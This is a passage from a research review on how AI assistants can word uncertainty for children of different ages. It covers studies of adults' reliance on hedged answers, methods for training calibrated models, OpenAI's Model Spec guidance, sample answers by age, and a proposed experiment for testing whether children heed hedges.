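Because the method relies on agreement, a model that wrongly answers "blue whale" all ten times learns to express certainty in that answer. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this and leave correctness to other training. Combining their method with the squared-error reward, which ties confidence to correctness, might address both problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also aims for faithful wording, using reinforcement learning.

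### How sure adults think the model is

Adults treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the beginning of an AI's reply. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it began with something like "I'm certain it's", and just as often when it began with "It's". When it began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

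In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 saw the AI's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the AI was right. When the hedges were reliable, people used them almost perfectly after about 20 rounds. Early confident mistakes lowered people's later scores more than early needless hedges did. One group's AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, while another's hedged five right answers early on. Once the AI became reliable, the first group scored 86% and the second scored 98%.

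The researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well people do. The game also let players look things up without penalty and showed them every mistake immediately, conditions few children have when doing homework.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches readers. They showed 301 adults answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations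 therefore conveyed little of what the models' internal confidence indicated about which answers were right.

Different wording could convey more of a model's confidence. People thought an answer was least likely to be right when its explanation began "I am not sure", more likely when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most likely when it began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated an assistant that matches its wording to its confidence, by keeping only the judgments in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test such an assistant with people.

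In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answer after reading the model's, and matching the model's wording to its confidence didn't make their answers more accurate. Readers could tell when the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, it was right only 33% of the time.

Long explanations made people more confident without helping them spot mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found much the same with 308 people, who relied more on an answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" and then writes three fluent paragraphs may therefore partly undo its hedge.

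In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that first-person hedges like the one in the title reduced overreliance. But people's reactions depended heavily on the exact wording, and the researchers recommend testing it with users before release.

Adults don't agree on what hedges mean. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take it to mean a higher chance when the outcome is serious, such as deafness, than when it is equally common but milder, such as insomnia. If adults vary this much, a fixed table matching phrases to probabilities can't be right for every adult, let alone every child.

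### Labels, percentages and sentences

A percentage seems to avoid this vagueness. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared percentages with other formats in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had a label for high or low confidence, some had "85%" or "30%", and some had a sentence, such as a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. Others had only source icons or no indicator.

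People who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. The difference was real but tiny, and about the same whether confidence was shown as a label, a percentage or a sentence. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust. Trust fell most when a wrong answer came with a high-confidence signal.

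The effect might be larger in ordinary use. Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could compare a "30%" with an "85%" on an earlier question. Participants also rated a screenshot instead of deciding whether to act on the answer. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that a percentage communicates doubt better than a simple sentence.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, three of them aged 16 or 17. One 17-year-old said that a confidence rating would help show "how much research I should put in myself", which is what designers hope for. But he also took a percentage to mean how accurately the chatbot had reported its source. On that reading, an accurate report of a bad website would get 100%. A 23-year-old thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

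The same 17-year-old suggested putting the doubtful parts of an answer in bold so that readers would know what to check. The idea is sensible, but marking individual words can backfire. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking doubtful connections between claims led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked long answers more efficiently when each doubtful passage came with an explanation and a suggested response than when they saw only confidence cues.

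### Training with a simulated listener

A developer can train a model on how listeners react instead of matching words to numbers. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) does this with two language models. The speaker model answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, and the listener model decides whether to accept each reply. Because the listener might otherwise recognize a correct answer, the researchers blank out the answer in each reply, which leaves the listener to judge mostly by how sure the speaker sounds.

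A program then compares the listener's decision with the truth and ranks the replies:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Training makes the speaker more likely to produce higher-ranked replies. It can use any wording, tone or detail that leads the listener to the correct decision, rather than choosing from a list of hedges.

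The researchers tested the result on five crowdworkers, using about 80 answers from the original model and 80 from the trained one. The crowdworkers accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model but only 17 from the trained one, and they accepted about as many right answers from each (31 and 30). The improvement is large, but five people are too few to show whether others would benefit as much.

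The trained model hedged more and answered "I don't know" more often. It also sounded more authoritative when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December, gave its confidence as 100% and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that users might find this annoying. It might also discourage a ten-year-old who had asked in earnest from asking again.

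The bigger problem for a children's assistant is that the simulated listener was a language model, which learns from text written mostly by adults. Suppose the speaker wrongly says "It might be a whale" and the listener rejects the answer. The program counts this as a success, so the speaker learns to do it again. If a six-year-old hears the same sentence and writes down "whale", that failure is never included in the training. Models may not even interpret hedges as adults do, which is the subject of *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026).

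Using a more childlike listener is difficult because if the listener ignores hedges and accepts everything, the ranking can only favour right answers over wrong ones, and training can't improve the speaker's wording. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on correctness alone for comparison. The simulated listener then gave a right answer a higher chance of acceptance than a wrong one 58% of the time, compared with 74% after the full training. A childlike listener could improve the speaker's wording only if some of the ten replies contained a signal that children respond to, perhaps "I don't know this one. Can you ask your teacher?"

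A model told only to react like a six-year-old would produce an adult's idea of a six-year-old. Simulating a child listener realistically would require records of real children accepting and rejecting answers from a single assistant, but most selective trust experiments recorded which of two people a child preferred.

### Three children and the same hundred answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers. It states 60 plainly, and 57 of those (95%) are right. It says "probably" in 20, of which 14 (70%) are right, and "might" in the other 20, of which 8 (40%) are right. If those percentages match the model's internal confidence, the model is perfectly calibrated and its wording is consistent. Now suppose three children use it.

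| Child | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all hedges | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Rejects only "might" answers | 71 | 9 | 8 |
| Rejects every hedged answer | 57 | 3 | 22 |

The first child gains nothing from the calibration and would do equally well with an assistant that never hedged. The third avoids nearly every mistake but rejects more than a quarter of the right answers. Testing the model alone could not reveal these differences, because the model is the same in all three cases.

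Which child does best depends on how harmful mistakes are. Rejecting the "might" answers avoids 12 mistakes and loses 8 right answers, which is worthwhile for most homework. Rejecting the "probably" answers as well avoids only 6 more mistakes and loses another 14 right answers. That is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might with a question about medicine.

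A fourth child could do better than all three by checking the hedged answers with a reliable source. This child would keep all 79 right answers and catch 18 of the 21 mistakes, but would have to look up 40 answers. With time for only 20, the child would do best to check the "might" answers, which would catch 12 mistakes. The hedges are most useful to this child, but only if checking is easy enough that the child does it.

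### When rewriting removes the hedge

A children's product may add a step in which a model rewrites its draft answer in short sentences and easy words. This step could easily remove the expression of uncertainty. For example, a model instructed to shorten sentences might cut "It is possible that this is a whale shark" to "This is a whale shark".

In the example, suppose rewriting removes half of the "probably"s and half of the "might"s at random. There are now 80 plain answers, and 68 of them (85%) are right, down from 95% before the rewriting. The most cautious child, who rejects every hedged answer, now accepts 12 wrong answers instead of 3. The model's internal confidence hasn't changed, and a developer who tests only the first draft won't see the problem.

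How often this happens will depend on the rewriting model and its instructions, so developers should count the hedges before and after rewriting. They can also avoid the risk by simplifying the answer first, then adding the hedge with ordinary code. Losing fine distinctions matters less, since a young child who can't tell "likely", "quite likely" and "very likely" apart loses nothing if all three become "probably".

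### From adults to children

Whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence doesn't depend on who is reading, so the gains from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning should carry over to a children's assistant if the model handles children's questions about as well as trivia. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual answers, so it is uncertain whether the gains would extend to long explanations or conversations.

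Adults clearly become less confident in an answer when a chatbot says "I'm not sure", and they accept fewer wrong answers from a model that has learned to hedge. Results from the Swedish students who heard an uncertain robot suggest that older teenagers respond similarly, though only 14 cases are relevant. For younger children, the evidence comes from how they respond to human speakers. It suggests that many eight-year-olds would understand a clear hedge, but many five-year-olds would still settle on the one answer they heard. None of the training methods described here has been tested with children, so nobody knows whether a better-calibrated model would leave them with fewer wrong answers.

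Among the adult results, the finding that 90% chose to look up a hedged answer seems least likely to apply to children. In that game, looking something up took one click and didn't lose participants any points, and they never had to find the answer themselves. A six-year-old may have to stop, find a grown-up and explain the question while the assistant's guess is still on the screen.

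## Writing the answer for a child of a given age

A confidence estimate shows how uncertain an answer is but not why, and the right wording depends on the reason. The developer therefore has to work out why the answer is uncertain, decide whether to give the answer, and then choose the words.

### Why the answer is uncertain

| Source of the doubt | Example | What the child can do about it |
|---|---|---|
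| Nobody can know | The number of dinosaurs that ever lived | Accept a rough answer |
| Experts disagree | The longest river | Learn both answers and the reason for the disagreement |
| The assistant lacks information | A dark photo, or a question with two meanings | Supply what is missing |
| The assistant may be mistaken | The name of an unusual fish | Check with a person or another source |

OpenAI (2025) gave a similar list in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public document on how it wants its models to behave. That list also included out-of-date information. An assistant can often search the web for current information before it answers, which is more useful to a child than hedging an old answer.

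It is a serious mistake to tell a child that nobody knows something when only the assistant doesn't know it, because a child who believes this has no reason to ask anyone else. An assistant should say "nobody knows" only when reliable sources support that claim. Otherwise, it should say something like "I don't know, but a librarian might."

To find out which case applies, a developer could have the model label each question with one of the four sources of doubt and have adults check a few hundred of the labels.

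### Whether to give the answer

The 2025 Model Spec told models, as a rule of thumb, to express uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does. It also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, and for children that depends on whether they act on hedges. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer that the child believes loses three, and no answer scores zero. The assistant is 65% sure of its answer. If the child will believe the guess however the assistant words it, guessing averages 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.40 points, so the assistant should say that it doesn't know.

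If a hedge makes the child check half the time, and checking catches every mistake, then only half the wrong guesses do any harm, and guessing averages 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 × 0.5 = +0.13 points. The same 65% estimate can therefore justify a hedged guess for a fifteen-year-old and "I don't know" for a five-year-old.

If the assistant declines, it should usually direct the child to another source of help. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) describe an AI toy that ran out of battery and told a 5-year-old to find a charger. The child began searching the house alone. Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that products direct children to a trusted adult at moments like this.

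Telling a child to check with an adult won't always work. Some 9- and 10-year-olds imagined using AI for guidance when adults are unavailable, according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*. For a homework question, the assistant can suggest another way to check the answer, such as using the index of a school book. For a question about something dangerous, it should tell the child to wait until an adult can look.

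### Where to put the hedge

A hedge should go next to the claim that is in doubt. A child who reads "This is a very big fish. I think it's a whale shark, but the photo is dark" can tell that the assistant is sure about "fish" but not about "whale shark". If the assistant ends a paragraph with "I may be wrong about some of this", the child has to guess which part is in doubt. The 2025 Model Spec allowed hedges in either position.

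The assistant should explain its doubt in one short sentence that shows the child what they can do about it. If the assistant says "The photo is dark," the child can take a better one, and if it says "I often mix up big sharks," the child can check elsewhere. It should say that it often mixes up big sharks only if test results show that it does, because a model can easily produce a plausible excuse.

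OpenAI suggested that an assistant say "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when its best guess could well be wrong, and advised against giving percentages unless someone asks for them. "I think" may be too weak a signal of doubt for teenagers, who can take it as politeness. "I could be wrong about the name" is harder to misread. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI also recommended round numbers and words such as "about", which suit children too.

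### "How many dinosaurs ever lived?"

Nobody can know the exact number, but the assistant can be certain it was huge. The answers for age 4 in this and the next two examples are for a voice assistant, since most 4-year-olds can't read.

| Age | Answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | "Lots and lots! So many that nobody could ever count them." |
| 7 | "Many billions. Nobody can know the exact number, because most dinosaurs left no bones behind." |
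| 10 | "Many billions, but nobody can work out the exact number. Most dinosaurs died without leaving a fossil. If someone tells you an exact number, ask how they counted." |
| 15 | "Many billions, but an exact total is impossible. Scientists have estimated that about two billion *T. rex* lived, and even that could be far too high or too low, because they had to guess how many were alive at one time. If you meant species, scientists have named more than a thousand." |

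All four versions start with what is certain. Young children tend to want an amount, and "many billions" gives them one without a made-up exact number.

The question is also ambiguous, since it could mean individual animals or species. A seven-year-old probably means individual animals, so the assistant can assume that. The fifteen-year-old may be writing about biodiversity, so a sentence about species is worth adding.

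### "What is the longest river?"

Most reference books say the Nile. Some researchers say the Amazon, because people disagree about where each river begins and ends.

| Age | Answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | "The Nile. It's a very, very long river in Africa." |
| 7 | "Most books say the Nile, in Africa. Some scientists think the Amazon, in South America, is longer." |
| 10 | "Most books say the Nile, which is about 6,650 kilometres long. Some scientists think the Amazon is longer, because they disagree about where the rivers start. If this is for a worksheet, your teacher probably expects the Nile." |
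| 15 | "Most reference works say the Nile, at about 6,650 km, with the Amazon at about 6,400 km. Some researchers have measured the Amazon as longer by choosing a different source and mouth. In an essay, mention both and say whose measurement you're using." |

If a child of any age asks which river is the longest, "I think it's the Nile" would be a poor answer because it presents a dispute between experts as the assistant's own doubt. A child who looked it up would find "the Nile" in a book and conclude that the matter was settled.

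Leaving the dispute out of the version for age 4 is the most debatable choice here. A 4-year-old is unlikely to do anything differently after hearing about the Amazon, so the assistant can skip it under the 2025 rule of thumb. But someone who wants children to learn early that experts disagree could reasonably use the version for age 7.

### "Is this mushroom safe to eat?"

The assistant may misidentify the mushroom, and a photo may not show the features needed to identify it. A mistake could kill the child. If a wrong "yes" loses 10,000 points instead of three, an assistant that is 99% sure would still lose about 49 points on average by answering "yes" to a child who checks half the time. It should decline to say that the mushroom is safe, but it shouldn't hedge about what to do.

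| Age | Answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | "Don't eat it! Leave it there and go and get a grown-up." |
| 7 | "Don't eat it. A photo can't show if a mushroom is safe, and some make people very ill. Go and tell a grown-up. If you've already tasted it, tell them right now." |
| 10 | "Don't eat it. Some deadly mushrooms look just like ones people eat, so a photo can't show if one is safe. If anyone has eaten some, tell an adult straight away, even if they feel fine." |
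| 15 | "Don't eat it, even if an app says it's safe. Deadly species such as the death cap can look like edible ones, and a photo may not show the differences. If anyone has eaten some, call a poison centre or emergency services now. Symptoms can take many hours to appear." |

None of these answers names the mushroom. If the assistant says "It looks like a field mushroom, but don't eat it", a child may remember the guess and forget the warning. The assistant also shouldn't say that the photo is blurry, even if it is, because the child may take a sharper one and ask again.

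In a similar example from an OpenAI document, a user sends a blurry picture of a pill bottle. The approved reply asks for the medicine's name, and guessing that it is ibuprofen counts as a violation. Asking works for an adult, but if a seven-year-old sends that picture, the assistant should tell the child not to take any of the pills and to fetch a grown-up.

### Which choices have evidence behind them

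No experiment has compared these answers with other versions. The table shows which choices follow fairly closely from experiments and which rest on judgment.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Avoid "it must be" as a hedge for young children | Experiments with 4- and 5-year-olds, most of whom barely distinguished "has to be" from "is" |
| Give young children an amount, not just "nobody knows" | Partly experiments: 5- and 6-year-olds preferred an expert who gave an exact number, but the researchers didn't test a rough one |
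| Tell a ten-year-old why an exact number is impossible | Partly experiments: children from about 9 preferred the expert who said this, but the researchers didn't test it without a reason |
| Name both rivers at age 7 | Judgment, because 5-year-olds tend to settle on one possibility |
| Keep answers short | Experiments with adults, whose confidence rose with longer explanations |
| Use words instead of percentages | Judgment for children; percentages had no advantage with adults |
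| Put the hedge beside the doubtful claim | Judgment |
| Leave out the mushroom's name | Judgment |
| Send the child to an adult | Judgment; the experiments don't show how often children would go |

### How often to express doubt

In "Honest Ignorance" (2026), Franny proposes that children's assistants express far more doubt than they do now. Franny argues that content filters and AI literacy lessons deal with what an assistant says, but children also judge an answer by how fluent and sure it sounds, and chatbots sound fluent and sure about everything. Franny expects this to lead children either to depend on chatbots uncritically or to reject them altogether, and neither response gives them practice in checking. Under the proposal, an assistant would provide knowledge without doing the reasoning, state its uncertainty, admit its errors and pass complex questions to people.

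In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) say they want students to learn that admitting ignorance is part of knowing a subject. Their research group develops lessons in history and in judging online sources. In a pilot study, they asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student said that it "touches on everything you could think of to ask", and another praised its detail.

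Wineburg and Ziv think the chatbot's confident tone is a likely cause, but both of these students praised how much the answer covered, not how sure it sounded. If that is typical, a long answer with a few hedges would impress students just as much, and a shorter one that named its sources might help them more.

One argument against frequent hedging is that hedges stop being informative if an assistant hedges everything. OpenAI also treated needless hedging as a minor fault. In one of its examples, a model lost marks for adding "If I remember correctly" to a correct answer that is easy to find online.

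Franny has a good reply, which is that the proposal's objection to chatbots' confidence cues is that they are inaccurate. On that reading, the proposal calls for hedges that match the model's real uncertainty, and today's chatbots hedge too rarely for overuse to be the main problem. But matching hedges to uncertainty requires a good confidence estimate. A developer who simply instructs a model to express doubt more often may cause it to hedge correct answers.

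Hedging can also reduce learning, since preschoolers often fail to learn a word from a speaker who sounds unsure. Supporters of hedging can answer that this is a benefit when the word is wrong. Wineburg and Ziv would add that weighing evidence matters more than collecting answers. That argument is persuasive for a fifteen-year-old writing a history essay, but much less so for a four-year-old learning the names of things.

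Young children tend to prefer confident speakers. Supporters of hedging can reply that a hedge is supposed to lower trust in the answer it comes with, and that preschoolers don't seem to hold ordinary hesitation against a speaker for long. Critics also worry that a child who finds the honest assistant disappointing can switch to one that always sounds sure, which no developer can prevent alone.

Another way to teach children that AI makes mistakes is to let them watch it fail. Researchers at the University of Washington built AI Puzzlers, a game in which children solve visual puzzles that are hard for AI and then watch an AI attempt them. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center reports that players aged 6 to 12 expected the AI to succeed, were surprised when it failed, and began questioning and correcting it. When they asked it to explain a solution, the explanation often didn't match the solution. The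 children played with researchers present, so this doesn't show that they later doubted a chatbot at home, but it suggests that some of the teaching can happen outside the chatbot's answers.

A developer doesn't need to pick a rate of hedging in advance. If the assistant hedges whenever its doubt should change what the child does, the rate will depend on the questions. An assistant naming farm animals might hedge one answer in fifty, and one identifying beetles from blurry photos might hedge half of its answers. This approach leaves open whether years of well-placed hedges would make children better at checking answers, which is what supporters of hedging hope for most.

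### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. This value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which is at least a reason not to encourage overreliance.

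*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's update to its Model Spec dropped most of the style rules. Under the new version, models also shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear, which would rule out guessing just because a child dislikes "I don't know". OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

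The rules for younger users cover only ages 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. The second supports referring a teenager to a person, but none covers how to word an uncertain fact. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft, comes closer in a statement on the same page, recommending that trusted adults discuss young people's AI use with them to encourage "critical review of what AI bots offer".

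OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) says the new version should help teenagers think critically. Its Study mode gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that students could skip the tutoring by choosing "Show me the answer". The institute rated the product's overall risk as unacceptable, largely because of how it handled teenagers in crisis, so the rating is weak evidence of how well the product expresses doubt.

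OpenAI says it moves users into the teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18. But in the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. An assistant that doesn't know a child's age can still ask, or start the answer with the words a young child most needs. This is why all four mushroom answers begin with "Don't eat it".

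## Testing whether children read the signal

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to tell eight-year-olds "It might be a whale, but I'm not sure" whenever its confidence is low. The developer needs an experiment that shows whether this hedge helps children end up with fewer wrong answers or only makes them trust the assistant less.

### Three versions of one assistant

In the proposed study, each child makes a poster about unusual animals, and an assistant answers eight questions for it. Eight-year-olds in a pilot test couldn't answer these questions, so the children must rely on the assistant. Four of its answers are right and four are wrong. The researchers write all the answers in advance and rotate them, so that the assistant answers each question correctly for some children and incorrectly for others.

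Chance decides which version of the assistant a child gets:

- The plain version never hedges.
- The well-placed version hedges three of the four wrong answers and one of the four right ones.
- The random version hedges two wrong answers and two right ones.

Both hedging versions use the same four hedges, so they differ only in where the hedges go. The well-placed version includes some placement mistakes because real confidence estimates are sometimes wrong. Ideally, its error rate matches that of the developer's own assistant.

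Without the random version, the results would be hard to interpret. Hearing "I'm not sure" four times might make children wary of every answer, and that alone could lead them to accept fewer wrong answers from the well-placed version than from the plain one.

An experiment with adults shows how much it can matter whether an AI hedges the choices that are actually wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged whether an AI had picked the right puzzle piece. People who saw only the AI's ordinary messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that described the piece precisely and hedged choices the researchers knew were wrong. This group accepted 36% of wrong choices and 74% of right ones. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty,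 which barely predicted its errors, people heeded them but judged no better.

### The acceptance difference

The main measure is the *acceptance difference*, the share of right answers children accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. A child who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

Suppose that children accept 80% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones. The three versions would then produce these results:

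| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Acceptance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Random | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Well-placed | 75% | 65% | 70% | 10 points |

Random and well-placed hedges both lower children's trust by 10 points. Random hedges don't help the children, because they make them reject right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. With well-placed hedges, children reject more wrong answers than right ones. Measuring only overall trust would miss this difference.

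Something similar happened in a real experiment, except that trust rose instead of falling. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photos with technical specifications. Showing people the separate assessments behind the advice raised the share of correct advice they followed from 67.8% to 77.4%. But people also overrode wrong advice less often, 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. If everyone who didn't override the advice accepted it, the gap between how often people accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

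Research on misinformation makes the same distinction. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* separately reports how well people tell true news from false and how much they tend to doubt news in general.

A 10-point gain in the acceptance difference could come from children accepting more right answers or fewer wrong ones, and the difference alone doesn't show which. For a question about medicine, accepting fewer wrong answers matters much more, so the researchers should always report both acceptance rates alongside the difference.

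The table also assumes that a hedge affects only the answer it comes with. But a child who hears several hedges may start to doubt the plain answers too, or may stop noticing the hedges. The full experiment would show whether either happens. If both could be ruled out in advance, there would be little need for three versions, because researchers could calculate the benefit of good placement from children's reactions to single hedges.

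### What children do with an answer they doubt

Each answer comes on a card. The child can stick it on the poster, put it in a box for answers they don't believe, or leave it in a tray to check later. Only cards on the poster count as accepted. After the eighth question, the child takes any cards in the tray to an adult at another table, who looks up the answers. Each card checked takes a minute off a game the child has been promised, to represent the effort of checking at home.

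The researchers can then count the right and wrong facts on the finished poster. This is the result a parent would care about, and it could improve even if the first decisions didn't.

Children aren't told which answers were right until they have finished all eight cards. Feedback after each card could teach them during the session what a hedge means, and they rarely get such feedback at home. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to an AI's accuracy only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

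*Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 children aged 8 to 10 a similar set of choices in a biology game. They could accept each of an AI's suggestions, question it or look for evidence. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the AI's flawed suggestion, three looked for evidence and five questioned it. The AI's suggestions were always incomplete or partly wrong, so the results don't show whether the children noticed the flaws or would have doubted any suggestion. The game also offered "question" as an option, which may have given children the idea.

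A comprehension check comes last because running it earlier would draw attention to the hedges. The child hears one plain answer and one hedged answer again, then says how sure the assistant was of each and which is more likely to be wrong. If children fail this check and accept hedged answers as readily as plain ones, the developer should try different wording. If they pass but still accept the hedged answers as readily, new wording probably won't help much, and the developer should work on making answers easier to check.

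The researcher can also ask how the child would find out whether an answer is true. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard (2024) asked 174 children aged 4 to 7 whether surprising claims were true, how sure they were and how they would test them. Older children suggested better-targeted tests. A six-year-old may well understand a hedge and want to check the answer but not know how.

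### How many children the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in overall acceptance from 80% to 70%. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of independent answers needed for each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

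Eight answers from one child aren't independent, because some children believe nearly everything and others very little. If any two answers from the same child have a correlation of 0.2, the researchers need to multiply the number of answers they would otherwise need by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4. They then need about 700 answers, or 87 children, for each version.

The 0.2 is an assumption, with some evidence to support it. In Juteau and colleagues' repeated tests of preschoolers, scores on four confidence questions correlated at 0.41 when the questions were the same and 0.24 when they were different. This implies correlations between single answers of about 0.15 and 0.07, so 0.2 is cautious for that task. But children could easily differ more in how readily they believe a lone assistant. At a correlation of 0.4, the study would need 138 children per version, so a pilot study should estimate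 the correlation first.

Random hedges also lower overall trust, so a fall in trust doesn't show that children read the signal. By the same method, researchers would need about 130 children per version to detect the 10-point gap in acceptance difference between the random and well-placed versions, or roughly 390 for all three versions and 260 without the plain one. To show that the benefit differs by 10 points between two age groups, they would need about twice as many children of each age.

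Testing whether children react to a hedge at all takes a much smaller study. In the random version, each child hears both hedged and plain answers, so researchers can compare that child's reactions to the two. Around 20 children would be enough to detect a drop from 80% to 60%. A developer could run this test first and abandon any wording that children ignore.

Few existing studies are big enough for the main question. González-Oliveras and colleagues had only 18 disagreements with the certain robot and 14 with the uncertain one. They would have needed about 38 independent disagreements with each to detect even the large gap they observed. They also couldn't have calculated an acceptance difference for the robot's hedges, because it hedged only right answers. Flanagan and colleagues had about 50 children in each half of their experiment on a robot asking for help. With 50 children per version,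 the proposed study could reliably detect a gap of about 16 points but would often miss one of 10.

Larger studies are possible. Birch and colleagues tested 502 children in a single experiment, and Nagashima and colleagues tested 252 pupils during ordinary lessons.

### What a trust questionnaire can add

It would be much easier to ask children whether they trust the assistant. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) developed the K-AI Trust scale, a questionnaire for this purpose, with children aged 9 to 11 at one Italian primary school.

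The researchers first adapted an adult questionnaire with teachers' help and gave it to 289 children, but it worked poorly. Children had trouble with the word "machines", so the researchers replaced it with examples such as computers and Alexa. Children also struggled with abstract statements such as "My tendency to trust computers is high." To answer, a child must know what a tendency is, notice their own and compare it with some idea of normal. Answers to a negatively worded statement about distrusting computers hardly fitted with answers to the other statements.

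The researchers then wrote simpler questions. Eighty-five of the children asked ChatGPT some maths questions aloud and filled in the new version. After further changes, 85 children, mostly the same ones, tested the final nine questions. These include whether systems like ChatGPT are useful, whether they can make mistakes, and whether the child would rely on a computer for help.

The final scale is more consistent than the adapted adult one. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the answers to a set of questions go together, was 0.72, compared with 0.60. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum. But when Ragone and colleagues tested whether a single underlying level of trust could explain the answers, they reported a poor fit. Answers to a question about whether systems should ask permission before using personal data were almost unrelated to the other answers. Because the samples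 came from one school and overlapped so much, the scale is best seen as a promising first version.

The questionnaire can't replace the poster task. Four of its nine questions concern safety or personal data, so a child's score could rise because they feel their address is protected, and none is about a particular answer. Even a questionnaire that measured trust perfectly could give the random and well-placed versions the same score, because children accept 70% of answers from both.

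Children may also mean something else by trust, like the students in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops who called a deliberately wrong chatbot trustworthy. A child who learns from good hedges that the assistant is sometimes mistaken might report less trust while using it more sensibly.

The scale would still be worth including at the end of the session. Children might get better posters from the well-placed version but say they wouldn't want to use it again, and the acceptance difference wouldn't show the developer that problem.

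### How the test could mislead

**The answer choices affect the result.** An endorse trial forces a child to side with one of two informants. Asking about a single assistant avoids that, but young children tend to say yes to a plain yes-or-no question. The tray helps by letting children show doubt without saying the assistant is wrong.

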